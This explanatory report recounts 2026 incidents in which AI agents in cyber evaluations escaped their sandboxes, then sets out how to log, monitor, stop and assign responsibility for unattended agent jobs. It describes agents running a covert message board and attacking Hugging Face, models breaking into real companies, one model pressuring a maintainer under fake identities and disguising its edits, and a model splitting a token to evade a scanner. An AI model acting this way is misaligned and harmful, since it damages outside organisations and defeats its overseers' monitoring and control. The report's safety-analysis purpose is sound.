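Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can attack computers. In a typical *cyber evaluation*, the agent gets a *capture-the-flag* challenge: it must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a secret string, the flag. Testers usually turn off the filters that would make a released model refuse, because they want to measure everything the model can do. This leaves the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents in several such tests broke into the systems of real organisations, and in some cases months passed before anyone noticed.

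### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its training tasks and evaluations in isolated containers. Most agents were supposed to work alone, and many had no internet access. They sometimes needed software libraries, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service. Many containers shared one login for this service, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. As with GitHub in the nightly job, permission to use one service let the agents reach more than its owner intended.

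OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get. It guessed that an agent in another container might have the file, and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. Within two weeks, some agents were also using the service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the response didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

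On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents continued, and late on 4 July the volume of their activity made the package service unavailable. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

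By the end of 8 July, the agents had a new message board and had used previously unknown flaws to open a new route to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material about their test. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that users had exposed publicly and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

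Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to its network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found that the agents' files contained credentials Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

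Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study AI safety, examined the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Fortune (2026) reports that they covered only 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. They didn't assess how the company had responded, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

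### Why the agents kept going

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

The attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would check this. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

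Agents often recognised that they were going too far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Sub-agents can also mistake another model's decision for the user's order, but these two agents were not supposed to be able to communicate. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But during the busiest period, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined the attack.

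Faults in the training environment had probably encouraged the probing that later exposed faults in the test environment. In one training task, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack.

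### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now limits outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some of them need. Risky code now has to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and a separate set around the cluster. OpenAI also removed the package service from the environment where the agents had used it.

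OpenAI now requires a monitor to read the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation where the model uses tools. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when the evaluation continued even though responders had found real misuse.

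OpenAI says this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor's detection of these behaviours using what it learned from the incident, so this result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a different incident.

### Tests that were open by mistake

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. All six used test environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

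Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* had a fictional target whose name matched a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026.
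- *An unreleased test model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest of these runs was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic promised closer monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on outside testing firms. According to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company also paused some AI training and reorganised.

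Other developers had used the same firm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website in an Irregular test because the site had the same name as the fictional target. This may have been the same challenge that misled Opus 4.7. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar case the next day. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had also changed the other company's internal systems.

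Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test run by Irregular in May. Willison (2026) quotes a press report that Google knew about the break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after journalists asked. Google said it hadn't considered them worth disclosing, because the model did no harm and ended each intrusion once it identified the company as real.

Irregular said it had "unintentionally" made internet access available, according to CyberScoop. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that the firm also said nothing had broken out of a sandbox. The Record reported that the firm didn't give the total number of incidents in the account it published in August.

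### A trial with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately gave models internet access in a hacking challenge so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs between 25 and 28 July.

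In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

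Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none. These numbers are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and agents in other runs found and used them.

AISI's security team noticed the activity when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines. Nobody had been watching the evaluation itself as it ran. Doing so might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

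The table compares the main cases.

| | Meant to be closed | What was open | Who noticed | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internet access and contact between agents | A shared package service that could reach the internet | OpenAI's security monitoring | 22 days from the 27 June alert to the one that led to a shutdown | Narrower network access, stronger isolation, a 30-minute rule for severe alerts |
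| Anthropic | Internet access | A direct connection | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's case | About three months for the earliest runs | More monitoring, stricter checks on testing firms |
| Meta | Internet access | A direct connection | Unclear | Unclear | Irregular says no issues remain open |
| Google | Real companies' systems | The internet | The model recognised the real systems; who told Google is unclear | Tests in May, known to Google by July | Irregular says no issues remain open |
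| AISI | Everything outside the simulated network, but only as a rule of the test | The internet, deliberately | AISI's security team | Three days, then about an hour to contain | Finer network controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

An incident at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI falls between these types. According to an article republished by EDRM (2026), a professional body for electronic evidence, Moonshot had restricted network access with an allowlist, but the list allowed too much.

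### Bad set-up or bad behaviour?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (*Alignment* here means that a model does what its developers and users intend.) The cases at Irregular largely support this. Closing the connection would have prevented them all, and the models had reason to think a real company's website was part of the exercise. Even the models that behaved best, Gemini and Anthropic's unreleased one, stopped only after they had broken in, so a well-behaved model can still do harm if its prompt misstates what is real.

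The open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised that its target was real. The false prompt doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct either, because the same model deceived people in AISI's trial, where internet access was part of the design. AISI's set-up contributed. Its prompt named some systems as off limits but didn't explain how agents could use the internet, and in some runs an error led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real. Willison isn't surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets.

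The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence for the behavioural explanation. OpenAI had meant the environment to be closed, but the agents worked to get out of it, in some cases after reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised. If the agents had behaved better, the attack would not have happened, despite the unknown flaws. A better environment might also have prevented it, for example one without impossible tasks or a service that all the agents could write to.

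The software around the model also made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. But even a hundredfold reduction, from 700 attacking agents to seven, might not have prevented the incident, because a single agent was enough to find the Hugging Face logins.

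Later disclosures suggest the behaviour isn't limited to hacking tests. Researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents working on what appeared to be web research tasks had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, confirmed in October that OpenAI agents had edited its sites and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool there. The same month, the *New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. Willison's collection includes all three reports. Blocking internet access wouldn't be a practical remedy for agents that need it to do their work.

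In an October experiment, the testing company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (andreyex.ru, 2026) reports that the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the mathematics benchmark, and looked for administrators' passwords, although nobody had told them to break in. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't verify this. Because the agents were told never to give up, the experiment is weak evidence about how agents behave by default, but it does show that a prompt can lead them to cross limits the prompt doesn't mention.

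A correct environment and a well-behaved model are separate requirements. Suppose 1% of test runs have an accidental opening, and an agent that comes across one misuses it 5% of the time. If the two are independent, one run in 2,000 causes harm (0.01 × 0.05), and halving either figure halves the risk. At OpenAI they weren't independent, because the agents willing to misuse an opening also searched for one and told the others. These agents got out of an environment that would have held an obedient one. AISI likewise concludes for its own tests that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

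Containment isn't enough either, because most useful agents, including the one in the nightly job, need some access outside the sandbox. Some nights the agent won't be able to fix the top bug with the access it has. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and the owner can make stopping easier by adding this to the prompt: "If you can't fix the bug within these limits, leave a comment explaining why and finish."

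## How can a person follow, stop and answer for work done unattended?

Suppose one morning the billing team finds a change to `billing/row_count.py` in the nightly job's draft pull request. The job's owner had told the model to leave that folder alone. In the description, the model wrote, "Corrected the row count. All tests pass." To explain the mistake, the owner has to find out whether the rule was still in the prompt when the model edited the file, what allowed the edit, and whether the model did anything else that night that the pull request doesn't show.

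### What a usable record holds

| What to record | In the nightly job | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The two o'clock schedule, and who last changed it | Whether a timer, a person or an outside event started the run |
| Prompts | The full text the harness sent on each call | Whether the model could still read the `billing` rule |
| Actions and results | Every edit, test run and upload, with its inputs, output and time | What happened, and in what order |
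| Decisions | The rule, classifier or person that allowed each action | Whether a control failed or nobody had set one |
| Identity | The agent or sub-agent, the account it used, and a label for the key (never the key itself) | Who acted, and what else that key could reach |
| Versions | Model, harness, settings, instruction files and skills | Whether anything had changed since the night before |

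Ge proposes logging every tool call with its arguments, its result, the time and the agent that made it. Such a log would show the edit, but not whether the rule was still in the prompt. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, Liu (2026) wants organisations to document the harness's configuration too, including its tools, permission rules, sandbox and way of managing context. Without that record, an investigator may know which model ran but not the conditions under which its output was turned into actions.

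Keeping the prompts takes little space. With 8,000 fixed tokens and 1,500 more for each step, the night's first forty-one prompts contain about 1.6 million tokens, or roughly six megabytes of text. Most of that is repetition, so the harness can store just the additions, about 68,000 tokens, and rebuild any prompt later. It also has to save every compaction summary to rebuild the prompts that follow.

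Liu argues that an organisation should keep these summaries as records it can inspect. The item that Codex receives after compaction is encrypted, so the organisation can't read it. In such cases, Liu recommends recording at least which model and prompt settings produced the item. The owner would then know when compaction happened, but not whether the item kept the `billing` rule.

A full record is sensitive because it contains the customer's complaint and any password the agent read, so the owner should limit who can open it. Replacing each password with a label marking where it appeared removes the secret but keeps the evidence that the agent saw it.

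The model's description of its work can't replace this record. The model generates that description from whatever remains in its context, so it can omit a step that compaction removed or misreport a test result. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* tells owners to read the transcript of a cloud run to confirm what Claude did.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The version of OpenClaw that Ge examined kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. An agent that hadn't been attacked could also delete them, for example while clearing old files from a full disk. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, Mythos 5 edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

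Ge recommends an *append-only* log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, kept in storage that blocks overwriting or deleting a file for a set period. The prototype used a simpler local file. In its tests, a typical call took about 980 milliseconds to pass through all the controls. The model that judged the call took all but 18 of those milliseconds, so logging is unlikely to slow an agent noticeably.

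The harness can also make tampering visible by giving each entry eᵢ a code that depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

H is a hash function, a calculation whose result changes completely if any part of its input changes. If someone alters the twelfth entry, the twelfth code no longer matches. An intruder who controls the whole file could recalculate every code from that entry on, so the harness should regularly send the latest code to a separate system.

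Neither measure helps if the agent's own commands can write to the log, because false entries would be preserved along with true ones. A program outside the sandbox should write the entries. People can also remove evidence. Anthropic lets the owner of a cloud job delete the session from any run, so a company that relies on those transcripts needs its own copy.

### One action or the whole sequence

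With a good record, someone can review the run one action at a time or as a sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company added reviews of whole sequences. Its staff had limited, monitored access to a new model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

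In one test, the model was told to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The public project's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions instead, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and opened the pull request.

Another case shows how a sequence of actions can defeat a check on single actions. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps might well have approved it. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was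 getting around the scanner, so anyone reading the session would have known.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of each session. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

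Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and a replay doesn't reproduce a run exactly, so the test is evidence that the new safeguards catch more bad actions but doesn't establish how many more.

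OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access returned, but that finding covers only one monitored deployment. It published the finding on 20 July, the same day it discovered that agents in one of its evaluations had attacked Hugging Face.

This review takes time. The forty steps before the forty-first prompt contain about 60,000 tokens, or 45,000 words, which would take a person three hours to read. With a monitor, people need to read only the runs it flags, but some of those will be false alarms. OpenAI says its first version was "deliberately conservative" and that it has been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no numbers for the alarms or the reviewers' time.

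Suppose one run in a hundred goes wrong, and the monitor catches every bad run but also pauses 5% of the good ones. In a year, the owner of the nightly job would get about four real alarms and eighteen false ones. Checking them would take about seven hours, at twenty minutes each. A company with 500 such jobs would need roughly two people working full time on alarms, and more than four-fifths of those alarms would be false.

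A sequence of actions may also do damage before it looks suspicious, so fixed refusals still have to cover irreversible actions. For other actions, a pause suits unattended work better than an approval prompt, because pauses are rare and a paused bug fix can usually wait until morning.

### Stopping the nightly job halfway

Suppose the monitor pauses the job at 2:40 and the owner, who is awake, decides to end it. By then the agent has uploaded a branch, opened the draft pull request and started a sub-agent to look for similar bugs. The owner has five things to do.

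1. *End the run itself.* Typing "stop" only adds text to the next prompt, and a model can acknowledge the instruction and carry on. Liu cites an OpenClaw agent that continued to delete a security researcher's emails through repeated instructions to stop. The owner should end the session or its process with the harness's own controls.
2. *End the other sessions.* A sub-agent that runs as a separate process may continue after the first agent has ended. If the team also has a routine that reviews new pull requests, the draft has already started a separate session.
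3. *Revoke the credentials.* Cancelling the job's GitHub and Linear tokens cuts off every process that depends on them, including any the owner hasn't found. If the agent is doing serious damage, this should come first. It will also break any other job that shares the tokens, which is a good reason to give each job its own.
4. *Cancel future runs.* In Anthropic's cloud service, a switch pauses the schedule. A routine can have other triggers as well, so the owner should remove any GitHub trigger and revoke the token that lets other programs start the job.
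5. *Save the record, then undo what can be undone.* Discarding the virtual machine first may destroy the only evidence. After copying the logs, the owner can close the draft, delete the branch and reverse any change in Linear.

Reversing an action does not always remove its effects. OpenAI's staff quickly closed the public pull request that their model had opened, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it in record-breaking entries. Similarly, if tonight's draft exposed the customer's details in a public repository, anyone who read them before it was closed would still know them.

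Loops inside an open Claude Code session are easy to leave running by accident. Anthropic explains that pressing Ctrl+C twice in an idle background session only detaches the user from it, and a loop that sets its own pace keeps going. Pressing Esc before detaching stops the loop. The user can also ask for a list of scheduled tasks and cancel each by its ID. Resuming an old session to find out what happened restores its unexpired recurring tasks, which can then run again, so an investigator should read a saved copy instead.

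In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that one wrong decision by an agent can lead to further actions that make things worse. The longer it takes to stop an agent, the more harm it can do. If four agents each act every twenty seconds and the owner needs ten minutes to stop them, they take 120 more actions before they stop. A practice run on a harmless job would show how long stopping them takes.

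Under Liu's practical test, a harness interrupted halfway through a task should not repeat destructive actions, lose track of what has already happened, or continue without fresh authorisation. The nightly job would fail this test the first time it restarted at 2 a.m. the next day and opened a second draft.

### What one switch covers

To stop all such jobs at once, an administrator of an Anthropic Team or Enterprise plan can turn routines off for every member. This stops existing routines and prevents new ones, and members can't override it from their own machines. The documentation doesn't say whether a run already in progress ends immediately, so in an emergency an administrator should also check for open sessions and revoke their credentials.

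The switch applies to cloud routines. The scheduler inside Claude Code sessions has a separate setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1`, which also stops tasks that people have already scheduled. Timers on company servers and agents from other vendors need their own controls. The switch stops useful jobs along with the one that went wrong.

A company can do better only if it knows what it is running, and routines make that harder because each belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with colleagues. The company therefore needs its own inventory. Each entry should give the job's purpose, a responsible person and a deputy, every trigger, where it runs, the accounts and keys it uses, how to stop it, and the date someone last checked that it was still needed. An agent could draft the inventory, but an automated search will miss any job in a place it can't reach.

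### Who answers for the job

Four parties shaped what happened to `row_count.py`. The person who wrote the job put the `billing` rule in the prompt, where compaction could remove it, instead of writing a deny rule. The operator, the company or team that runs the job, gave the job a key that allowed changes to the folder and decided who would watch the job. The harness maker decided what a summary keeps and which edits go unreviewed. The model maker trained the model that left the rule out of the summary and then edited the file.

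Each party should answer for the part it could have changed. The author can narrow the job, and the operator can restrict its access and appoint someone to respond to alarms. Neither can repair a harness that ignores a deny rule or fails to log an action. A harness maker should give its users controls that work as described and say honestly what they don't cover, and a model maker should test how the model behaves over long runs. Anthropic and OpenAI make both the harness and the model for their own products. In a small team, the author and the operator may be the same person. Legal liability is separate and depends on contracts and local law.

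Responsibility is hardest to trace when a routine's owner has left the company. Everything the routine does through connected accounts appears under the owner's name, including code changes, Slack messages and Linear tickets. If the company leaves those accounts open, the routine can keep producing work under the former employee's name, and alarms may go to a mailbox nobody reads. If the company closes them, the routine will probably fail, and the team may not notice for weeks. Anthropic's documentation doesn't cover what happens to a routine when its owner leaves.

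The company should therefore check for scheduled jobs whenever someone leaves, and either stop each one or give it to a named successor. A successor who recreates the routine shouldn't just copy the prompt, because the new routine could have much wider access than the old one. Anthropic includes all of the new owner's connected services by default, and the agent can use every tool in them, including those that change data, without asking. Where a service allows it, a separate account for the job lets colleagues tell the agent's actions from a person's in the log, but the account still needs a human owner.

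### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". For an agent like the one in the nightly job, a button that ended the first session but left a sub-agent uploading code would be hard to reconcile with that wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* summary adds that oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

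The Act also requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters as much as a stop button, as shown on 27 June, when OpenAI staff received an alert but the evaluation continued. Naming a supervisor who had no access to the account that owned the job would not meet this standard.

Few programming jobs will fall under these duties. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The nightly job that repairs spreadsheet exports probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a similar job that ranked applicants for a vacancy probably would. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the deadline for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date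 covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The wording of Article 14 has not changed.

A legal duty to oversee doesn't make oversight effective. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that overseers must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also quotes a speaker who doubts that people always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands even though they could reject them.

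The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations that follow it keep an inventory of their AI systems and decide who can shut down one that isn't behaving as intended. Both would be useful for the nightly job, whatever its legal category. But the framework dates from 2023 and covers AI in general, so it contains no guidance for an owner on sub-agents or a timer in somebody's personal account.

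Liu sees a wider gap in existing rules. Most cover either a model or a whole AI system and don't mention the harness, so an approval can cover a harness configuration that nobody examined. Liu proposes approving the model, the harness configuration and the application separately. Under this proposal, a company that had approved the nightly job for drafting fixes would review it again before letting it merge them, even if the model stayed the same. Liu also wants buyers to consider whether they can read an agent's records, interrupt it and replace its supplier, and to accept a slightly lower benchmark score for an agent that allows this.

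These recommendations are one researcher's and don't necessarily reflect the university's policy. They are based on a review of research and a comparison of existing products, and Liu doesn't test whether organisations that follow them have fewer incidents. Separate approvals could become a burden when vendors change their harnesses often. Liu suggests matching the effort to the risk, so an agent that only reads internal documents would need less review than one that changes databases or sends messages. If an organisation leaves out a safeguard, Liu wants it to document the omission as an accepted risk. For example, a team that decided not to keep the nightly job's prompts would have to record that decision before anyone needed the prompts.
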